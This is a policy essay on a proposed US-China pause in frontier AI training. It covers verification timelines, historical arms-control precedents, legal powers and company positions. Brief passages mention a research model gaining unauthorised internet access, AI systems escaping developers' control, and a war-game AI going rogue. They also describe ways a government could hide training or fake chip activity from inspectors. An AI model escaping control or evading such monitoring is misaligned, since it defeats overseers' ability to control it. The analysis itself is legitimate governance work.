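Preparing in public also gives cheats time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's modelling of a Chinese covert project already assumes that officials start diverting chips a year before the deal. Its 80 percent confidence interval for the share of the world's AI compute they could obtain is 0.1 to 1.4 percent. A longer public build-up might increase that share. Governments could limit the problem by tracking chip sales from the start.

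### Three precedents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how quickly rival states can begin inspections once they have agreed on the details. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on December 8, 1987. It entered into force on June 1, 1988, and inspections started on July 1, less than seven months after the signing. By the end of August, American teams had checked more than 100 sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

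The monitoring equipment took longer. The treaty allowed American inspectors to watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and to X-ray large containers leaving it. The inspectors arrived in July 1988, but their X-ray scanner did not begin operating until early 1990. In the AI schedule, people also arrive months before the machines they need.

In other ways the INF Treaty was easier. Negotiators had started work in 1981, although the talks broke off for more than a year, so both sides knew long before the signing what they would inspect. The inspectors counted missiles that belonged to governments, whereas data centres mostly belong to companies, and an operator can change what a chip does by loading different software. The treaty supports the schedule's early dates for visits and counts, but it provides little evidence about how long it would take to verify what the chips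 are doing.

The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran is closer in purpose, because it froze a programme while diplomats negotiated a more permanent deal. Iran and six world powers agreed on it in Geneva on November 24, 2013. The freeze began on January 20, 2014, and was supposed to last six months. The negotiators extended it in July 2014, again in November 2014, and then several times for a few days each in the summer of 2015. They reached a final agreement on July 14, 2015, and the interim limits stayed in place until that agreement took effect on January 16, 2016, almost two years after the freeze began.

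The Iran talks ran long because the diplomats disagreed about the permanent terms. For most of that time, nobody was waiting for new equipment, since IAEA inspectors already worked at Iran's main nuclear sites and had established ways to measure enriched uranium. During an AI pause, people would have to develop the equipment as well as agree on the terms, and the negotiators could still be arguing after the engineers had finished.

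The comparison with Iran also has limits here. Only Iran had to accept new nuclear inspections, whereas the United States and China would inspect each other. Iran also wanted relief from sanctions, which gave it a reason to keep extending the freeze. American AI companies would probably lobby to restart training early. A freeze on AI training might therefore be harder to extend, and a missed deadline could end the deal.

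In the third case, scientists paused some of their own work. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended resuming most of the work under safety precautions, but not the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines on June 23, 1976, almost two years after the letter.

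The moratorium began quickly because it was voluntary, the field was small, and leading researchers had proposed it themselves. Few companies had money at stake. Nobody built a system to catch cheats, so the moratorium offers no evidence about how fast governments could install verification. It does show that writing rules for a restart can take a long time, even among colleagues who broadly trust each other. Berg's field partly restarted after seven months because scientists could separate the riskiest experiments from the rest. AI developers may find that harder, since nobody can reliably predict before training a new model what it will be able to do.

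### How fast one company can stop

OpenAI showed in 2026 that an AI company can halt training almost immediately when it wants to. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November it reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

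The stop order should therefore be the easiest part of the schedule for companies that intend to obey it. But OpenAI controlled the machines, could ask its own staff what was running, and decided for itself when it was safe to start again. It did not have to convince a competitor that it had stopped. If the Chinese or American government announced a similar halt tomorrow, the other would have no equivalent way to check. Most of the 10 to 18 months in the schedule goes into solving that problem.

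### What could be ready, and when

The table combines the reconstructed schedule with the evidence from the precedents. The confidence ratings are judgements about the engineering and inspections, made on the assumption that both governments want the deal to work.

| Time since the deal | No preparation | Devices tested beforehand | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Large sites declared and many of them inspected | Large sites inspected, fast cables unplugged, first devices installed | High for the inspections, low for finding every hidden chip |
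| 6 months | Most chips registered, fast cables unplugged at large sites | Devices working at most large sites, joint trial under way | Moderate |
| 12 months | Simple caps at the largest sites, no joint trial yet | Devices at most declared sites, joint trial complete | Moderate with preparation, low without it |
| 24 months | Devices at most declared sites, joint trial complete | The same, with the first security features inside chips | Fairly high for the devices, low for the chip features |

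Six months is probably enough to make large-scale training at known sites difficult and risky. It is unlikely to be enough to build a system that either government would trust to withstand a determined attack, even if engineers had prepared. Twelve months could be enough, but only if both countries had working designs before the deal. Without them, governments that promised to finish within a year would probably have to extend the pause or restart training with weaker checks than planned.

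These dates could also slip for political reasons, as happened with Iran. The engineering estimates are uncertain too, because they come from a few people and the largest tests so far cover only a few racks of chips. A trial in one full-size commercial data centre, with a team trying to cheat, would reveal more about the schedule than further estimates. The United States could run one now without waiting for China.

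## Who would have to agree, and could governments order the pause?

The opening pause can't begin until the American and Chinese governments both want it, and neither has yet said that it does. AI companies would also have to stop training, willingly or under orders. Chip makers would have to open their sales records, and the countries where they operate would have to let them.

### Why Washington might accept or refuse

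In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives three reasons for the United States to want a deal, so an official who rejects two of them might still accept the third. First, an AI company could lose control of the AI it builds. Second, if the company kept control, its chief executive or the president could use superintelligence to become a dictator, which should worry anyone who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy. Third, other countries might go to war rather than let that much power build up in one place.

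American companies are ahead, and Kokotajlo thinks this probably makes the United States less likely than China to want a deal. Plan A would also make American companies publish their training methods, which he calls "a serious concession to China". In return, the scenario locks in some of America's advantage in compute, and Kokotajlo says negotiators could shift the terms further toward either side.

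Friedman doubts that any terms would satisfy both sides. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept America decisively ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring wouldn't settle this disagreement over who gains from the deal, because it can only detect violations.

This is a strong objection to Plan A as a whole, but it applies differently to the opening pause. Companies don't have to publish their research until training resumes, and both countries stop where they are, which preserves an American lead that Kokotajlo put at about six months when he spoke to Lawfare. The United States should therefore find the pause easier to accept than the rest of the plan. China should find it harder, because it would be stopping in second place and trusting the United States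 to share its research later. Chinese negotiators would probably want the restart terms in writing before they stopped anything, which could delay the pause by months.

### Why Beijing might accept or refuse

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe that time is on their side. As long as both are true, he expects them to refuse a deal. They might change their minds if they see more incidents in which AI systems escape their developers' control, or if they conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives, in which case a deal would be better than losing.

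Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still refuse. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its security. It might prefer weaker AI that it fully controls to stronger AI under a system that lets foreigners inspect sensitive research and limit military projects.

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Chinese researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, examines Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause. The researchers accept that such a pause would need both countries but expect neither to join, because "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They point out that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and that thousands of startups and academic labs also work on AI. They add that several generations of models would come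 and go while diplomats negotiated.

Few startups and academic labs have enough chips for frontier training, so the point about them is weaker than it looks. The researchers' suspicion of American motives may be harder to overcome. They note that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before it published its proposal, and that it was reportedly helping the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A second analysis from Fudan University describes a bill in Congress to tighten China's access to chipmaking tools. It also describes a May 14 report, published three weeks before Anthropic called for international coordination, in which the company warned that Chinese labs could exploit loopholes in export controls to narrow the gap.

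These academics' analysis suggests that an American company would be a poor choice to take the proposal to Beijing. But they aren't officials, so their analysis doesn't show what the Chinese government would decide.

The last official talks between the United States and China on AI risk, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. If lifting them is still China's priority, negotiations over a pause would probably turn to chips early. Friedman, who is otherwise sceptical of Plan A, counts conditional relief from export controls among the steps worth trying.

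Kokotajlo thinks the chip export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. Because they led to smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. It could sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

### Chip makers and their host countries

The most important chip companies outside the two countries are TSMC in Taiwan, the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. During the opening pause, inspectors would mainly need these companies' records. Countries other than the two also have many data centres, and Epoch AI's figures imply that those countries have received roughly 18 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. That is far more than anyone expects either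 government to hide, so a pause covering only the two countries would leave a large gap.

*Introducing Plan A* treats this as easy to fix, because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman thinks this underestimates the other countries' bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union could all hold out for security guarantees, access to technology or exemptions for their own industries.

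Recent history partly supports both views. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. Both agreed, but Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine to eleven months after the American ones. A delay that long would take up most of a one-year pause. Opening records to inspectors would be a smaller sacrifice for these countries than giving up sales was, so they might agree faster. Kokotajlo says the United States and China should consult them from the start, and expects bringing in most major countries to take a year or two.

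### What the companies have endorsed

In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw less value in pausing alone, which would change who was in front without giving governments and the public a way to decide what should happen next. Anthropic also said that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but it didn't propose answers.

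OpenAI soon took a similar position, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had previously called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". On June 8, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) set out a company plan that included a new international organisation. The organisation should enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

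On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which 1,224 people had signed by the next day. The signers asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers: "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

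The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one rough count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

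OpenAI's leaders became more specific in the autumn. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In its *AI policy window*, OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with new safeguards before each increase.

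The November proposal is closer to the rules Plan A would need after the pause than to the pause itself. It would limit capability, so companies could keep training models below the limit, and inspectors would have to measure each new model's capability instead of checking that nobody is training one.

None of these statements commits a company to stopping for months while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows alone could lose its business. Investors also have reasons to object, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The companies would probably find it easier to accept an order that bound all of them than to volunteer.

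### The Trump administration's changing position

The White House did not support Anthropic's proposal in June. Two days before Anthropic published it, President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary partnerships with AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fears about risk to win rules that would protect it from cheaper competitors. But on June 12 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. By late July, Altman was telling reporters that he and White House officials had discussed the need to pace AI.

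Nolan describes American AI policy that summer as chaotic and quickly changing. Over two months, the administration restricted some advanced models and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency.

None of this amounted to support for a pause. Kokotajlo still finds the June intervention encouraging, because an administration that had condemned AI regulation changed course very quickly once a model frightened it. But a pause would have to last for up to a year, and the administration could change course again in that time.

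### What a president could order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 is the best evidence of what the American government can do without new legislation. The department used its export-control powers to cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers that month and restored them on July 1. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

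These cases show that the government can act within days, but both times it restricted access to finished models, and neither company had to stop training. Export law covers foreigners' access to American technology, even when they work in the United States. A president could use it to disrupt training at companies that rely on foreign researchers. It is poorly suited to stopping a company whose American staff train a model on American chips and don't share it.

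Emergency powers have a similar gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. Government lawyers could argue that the race with China qualifies as such a threat, but they would have more trouble justifying an order to stop a purely domestic training run.

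The courts have rejected a comparable order before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks that he had no authority to do so without Congress. If a court struck down an order to stop training as quickly, American companies could restart in the third month of the pause, while Chinese companies were still under orders to wait.

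Getting information out of companies is easier. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about military supplies, to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in 2025, but a president could issue another, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the act.

Showing the information to China is harder. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. Foreign inspectors would also need physical access, and government inspections of private premises generally require the owner's consent or a warrant. These obstacles matter most for whole-lab inspection, since counting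 chips reveals much less.

The Chemical Weapons Convention ran into these problems in the 1990s. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass a law that let international inspectors into private chemical plants and protected the companies' secrets. Inspections of commercial plants began only in 2000. If an AI pause took as long to arrange inspections, it would be over before the first foreign inspector arrived. Governments could avoid this delay if Congress passed the law before a deal, or if the companies consented to inspections.

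The table separates what a president could try immediately from what would need legislation.

| Step | What a president could do at once | What Congress could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Ask companies to stop, or issue an emergency order and expect a lawsuit | A clear power to halt training, with penalties |
| Declare chips and training runs | Demand reports under the Defense Production Act | A permanent register |
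| Admit foreign inspectors | Arrange visits to companies that consent | A right of entry, with protection for trade secrets |
| Let companies coordinate | Sponsor a voluntary agreement, or promise that federal prosecutors won't sue | An explicit antitrust exemption |
| Make a commitment to China | Sign an executive agreement | Approval of a treaty, by two-thirds of the Senate |

A president could probably start a pause this way if the companies cooperated, but would struggle to keep it going if one of them sued. A later president could also abandon an executive agreement, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear deal with Iran.

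Congress has not shown that it would act quickly. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, backed the employees' statement a week after it appeared and called for mandatory AI rules, but he is only one member of the House.

Friedman argues that China's government can direct companies and infrastructure much more easily than Washington can, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to the military. Beijing could therefore probably stop its companies sooner, but would find it harder than Washington to convince outsiders that they had stopped. Friedman criticizes Plan A for assuming that each country has the other's strengths.

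### Could the companies agree among themselves?

A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification immediately, without waiting for governments. The writers still wanted government action, but thought AI was moving too fast for it.

An agreement between AI companies to pause could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay new products looks a lot like one to limit output. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that justification from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, which could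 be enormous in this industry. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

The companies have safer options under antitrust law. Any of them can pause alone. They can also jointly ask the government for rules, because antitrust law generally protects petitions to government. The July statement was a request of this kind. A government order is safer too, because companies that obey it separately haven't made an agreement with each other.

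If the government wanted the companies to negotiate directly, it could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the Act would also protect an agreement to do less of something, since its purpose is to support national defence and it is usually used to increase supplies.

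### Starting at home or with China

In the scenario, the United States does little to restrain its companies until it has a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is one of his possible regrets. He now thinks the US should introduce serious domestic rules first, which would make a deal more likely. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had criticised the plan for accepting Washington's assumption that America can't regulate AI unless China does too. Kokotajlo came to agree, partly because many Americans already want regulation whatever China does.

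He tentatively suggests making companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and at most 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they currently use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. That fits his separate estimate that research with a tenth of the compute would go about a third as fast. Cutting the research share from 50 to 20 percent leaves research with two-fifths of its current compute, which by the same relationship would slow it by about 35 percent.

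The main worry is that China would catch up. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only helped the least cautious developers. Kokotajlo expects China to gain only a little, because Chinese companies copy so many American ideas that slowing the United States would slow them too. This argument is stronger for a modest slowdown than for a full pause. If American companies stopped training, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, and after that only their smaller supply of chips would hold them back.

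A joint start avoids that problem but takes longer to arrange, and either government could block it. The two approaches also work well in sequence. The United States could adopt a compute rule and pass the necessary laws on its own, then save the full halt for a deal in which China stops at the same time. Congress would have time to write rules for foreign inspectors, and American negotiators could show that their own companies already obeyed limits. But the United States would have less to offer in the talks, since it would already have made some concessions.

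### How likely is agreement?

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman cites a slightly lower range of 3 to 15 percent, perhaps because it doesn't include similar plans. After the July statement, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for Plan D, in which companies race as fast as possible, from 30 to 20 percent. These are personal guesses about the whole plan. Governments could agree to pause training in a crisis without carrying out the rest of Plan A, so the chance of an opening pause may be higher than these estimates.

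The most common objections are still that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answers both with "Not with that attitude" and tells critics to work out an alternative. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't solve Friedman's problem of finding terms that both governments prefer to no deal.

Kokotajlo's best evidence that governments might change their minds comes from about 100 war games his team has run, in which participants play governments and companies during an AI crisis. In a substantial minority of the games, the United States and China agreed to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres. They usually did so after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue, when it was too late.

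## Does pausing first make a slowdown easier to agree and verify?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, they would still have to decide whether companies could keep training AI during the first year, while engineers install the checks that verify the slowdown. Plan A stops training during that time, but the governments could instead allow it under looser limits. The four main arguments for stopping first rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

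### AI keeps improving during the setup

If companies keep training during the setup, inspectors will end up supervising more capable AI than the AI that prompted governments to act. If some measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it would double three times in a twelve-month setup, an eightfold increase. The table shows the growth for other doubling times and setup lengths, including the 10 and 18 months in the schedule reconstructed earlier.

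| Length of setup | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 10 months | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 23-fold | 35-fold |

The four-month figure is an assumption, but at least one real measure has grown about that fast. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that it doubled roughly every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. The post cautions that the result may depend on METR's choice of tasks, which cover only coding. A time horizon ten times as long also doesn't make AI ten times as dangerous.

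METR's November assessment of Anthropic is more recent and draws on internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

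At twice the earlier pace, AI would progress as much during a twelve-month setup as it used to in two years. But Lorica notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Progress during that year would then equal 13 to 35 months at the old pace, or 17 months with other companies' models included.

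The pace could also keep rising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up much more. Part of AI progress comes from more training compute, which hasn't grown faster. The rest comes from better algorithms, which would have to be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast.

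Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally, making progress two to three times faster requires researchers' work to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because good ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic staff report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but if the pace of progress doubled over the year, the measure in the example would grow about twentyfold instead of eightfold.

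This argument assumes that a pause would stop most progress and that governments can't do the setup earlier, but neither is certain. Researchers could keep improving algorithms during a training ban, so growth wouldn't fall to zero. Engineers could also test much of the equipment before a deal. A milder limit would help too. Kokotajlo guesses that his proposed cap on research compute would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, which would cut the year's growth in the example from eightfold to between threefold and fivefold. Continuing progress is therefore a good reason to limit training from the first day, but a weaker reason to stop it completely.

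### A total ban is easier to check

During a pause, inspectors don't have to judge whether a training run is safe, because every large run is banned. A bandwidth cap like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested suits enforcing that ban, but it wouldn't help inspectors judge whether a permitted run is safe.

Once training resumed, they would need to know that. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Inspectors would have to judge whether each new model stayed below the ceiling, and regulators would have to judge its safety case. One critic of Plan A thinks nobody yet knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones.

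A pause also leaves a cheating company less compute for training than a partial limit would. Suppose inspectors can measure, to within five percentage points, the share of a company's compute used for training. During a pause, the company could secretly train with up to 5 percent of its compute. Under a rule that allowed 20 percent, it could train with up to 25 percent. It could also do forbidden work within the permitted 20 percent, such as letting AI systems design their successors.

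The ban only postpones the harder checks, though, so the delay is useful only if engineers and negotiators spend it preparing for them.

Some limits above zero may also be easier to check than this argument assumes. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says governments could verify the split of compute between training and inference already or in the near future. If they can measure the split, they can enforce a 20 percent limit on training's share just as well as a limit of zero. Reinforcement learning would make the split harder to measure in both cases.

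Exemptions would also make a pause harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of any training run claimed to be exempt. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a government restricting post-training could still allow training that makes models harder to misuse, or that serves narrow fields such as medicine. Companies would probably want to keep repairing their models' safeguards during a pause, since users keep finding ways around them.

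### Companies could rush to train before the limits start

Anyone who expects a limit has a reason to do as much as possible before it takes effect. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from October 31 while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban with the Soviet Union. The United States then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline.

AI companies could hurry too. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025 could complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about 34 days. That assumes OpenAI uses none of its compute for customers or other research, so a real run would take longer. But a few months' notice might be enough to train one more generation of models, probably with less safety testing than usual.

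A pause prevents this only if it comes as a surprise. Plan A's pause follows negotiations, which companies would hear about. Companies expecting a pause would have more reason to hurry than if they expected a milder limit, because a pause would restrict them more. Governments could discourage a rush by giving little notice, whether they planned a pause or only a cap. They could also count recent training runs against a company's later allowance, so that it gained nothing by hurrying.

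A pause does have an advantage over a limit that governments phase in. If a limit tightens over a year, companies have a reason to rush their training until the end of that year, whereas a complete halt leaves no legal training to rush. The rush could return when training restarts, because companies would have a year's worth of ideas, data and new chips ready to use.

### A pause could break the companies' momentum

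Some supporters of Plan S, the long halt, want to stop for a different reason, which is to interrupt the companies' habit of training one model after another so that people come to see training each new model as dangerous. A halt would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to explain why a company should stop, to the company, which would have to explain why it should start again.

This works only if the halt lasts long enough to change habits. One supporter of the idea thinks that would take several years, but the halt in Plan A lasts about one. During a one-year halt, companies would keep most of their researchers, investors and half-built data centres, and would spend much of the time preparing to restart. The momentum argument therefore supports Plan S better than it supports the opening pause.

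A halt of several years could break down before it ends. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. Even a short pause might make later limits more credible, because it would show that governments can stop frontier training.

### Slowing down gradually instead

A gradual slowdown could start at once and have no end date, so nobody would have to choose when to stop or restart. One proposal would spread as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years. If a measure that doubled every four months slowed by the same factor, it would double every 20 to 40 months. It would grow by only a quarter to a half in the first year, which is not much worse than a pause.

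To enforce this, governments would need a measure of AI progress that companies couldn't manipulate, and they don't have one. Compute is easier to measure, but as algorithms improve, companies can train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, governments would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year to keep capabilities constant. Critics of the idea add that choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment to pause.

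*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes limiting how often companies release models, which anyone can observe. Companies would agree on a minimum gap between frontier releases and lengthen it by, say, two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post points out that arms control often works in steps like these. New START, for example, gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits. A company that now releases a model every four weeks would release five in the first year instead of 13, and would take almost three years to reach a 24-week gap.

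However, release dates reveal little about what happens inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at its Mythos model, but that the pattern no longer fits once unreleased models are included. A company could follow the release schedule while privately using its best models to build better ones. Governments would then know less about the most dangerous work without having slowed it, so they would also need inspections or a limit on training.

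### Inspecting companies while they train

Governments could also install the checks without stopping training, starting with whole-lab inspection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. If that is right, inspectors could cover most AI compute before searching for small sites.

They would have to measure more than during a pause, including the share of research done by unsupervised AI agents. Choussat and Khoja suggest limiting post-training by measuring how much more capable it makes a model and blocking the model's release if the gain is too large.

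That test could come too late, because the stronger model already exists by the time inspectors measure the gain. The company may have used it for research, or a thief may have copied it. Permitted training would also make forbidden training easier to hide, and every false alarm would interrupt legal work. Inspectors couldn't use bandwidth caps at a site that was still training.

Governments could reduce these problems by separating training from inference. Choussat and Khoja mention converting some data centres to inference only. If each company trained models only at one or two named sites, engineers could unplug the fast cables everywhere else, and the most skilled inspectors could work where training continued. At most sites, this would be nearly as simple to check as a pause, and it would disrupt companies less. Someone would still have to decide which training runs to allow at the named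 sites.

Inspections could also make a later pause easier to agree. Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and policy work can lower the costs and security concerns that hinder future verification agreements. Inspectors who had watched a company train models for a year would also know better what its normal logs look like.

### Stopping only near recursive self-improvement

Governments could let training continue until AI was close to recursive self-improvement, and then stop it. Customers would benefit from new models for longer, and safety researchers could study systems more like the ones they worry about. But someone would have to recognise the right moment, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this would be hard.

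Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

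METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing still said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended filing on November 10 said that Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models.

This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even specialists had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If an international halt had depended on Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic would have supplied most of the measurements used to decide whether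 it had to stop.

A late trigger also leaves little time. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, during which a measure that doubles every four months would grow by more than half. Governments would then need another 10 to 18 months to set up full verification. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Governments shouldn't rely on a trigger that may leave them too little time to set up verification, even though progress could hit a bottleneck that METR didn't find.

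The trigger for a halt could come earlier. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. One proposal would similarly halt AI development while a well-equipped cheater was still two to three years from dangerous capabilities. The long margin allows for error, since an estimated three years might really be one. But the proposal's author thinks full recursive self-improvement is already only one to two years away. If so, the trigger would require a pause now, and perhaps the destruction of some existing models.

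### Must verification come before a pause?

Some people want no pause until engineers have built equipment that a hostile government can't defeat. Choussat and Khoja describe this view but reject it. Its supporters worry that China could fake the work its chips appear to be doing, perhaps by using lasers to change individual bits. They also expect both countries to refuse any equipment that might leak secrets. Solving these problems could take years of research.

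Whether to wait depends on how much a cheat could gain before the better equipment was ready. A small hidden stock of chips would probably help the cheat little in one year but could become much more dangerous over ten. A government can therefore accept weaker checks for a short pause than for a long slowdown, provided the checks improve if the pause continues.

Advocates of an interim deal rely on this difference when they propose starting with rough checks and building stronger equipment later. Waiting for the equipment could take much longer, because governments have little reason to mass-produce devices for an agreement that doesn't exist. Negotiators could also choose rules that need little equipment to check. For example, inspectors could check a ban on high-speed cables between server racks by looking for the cables.

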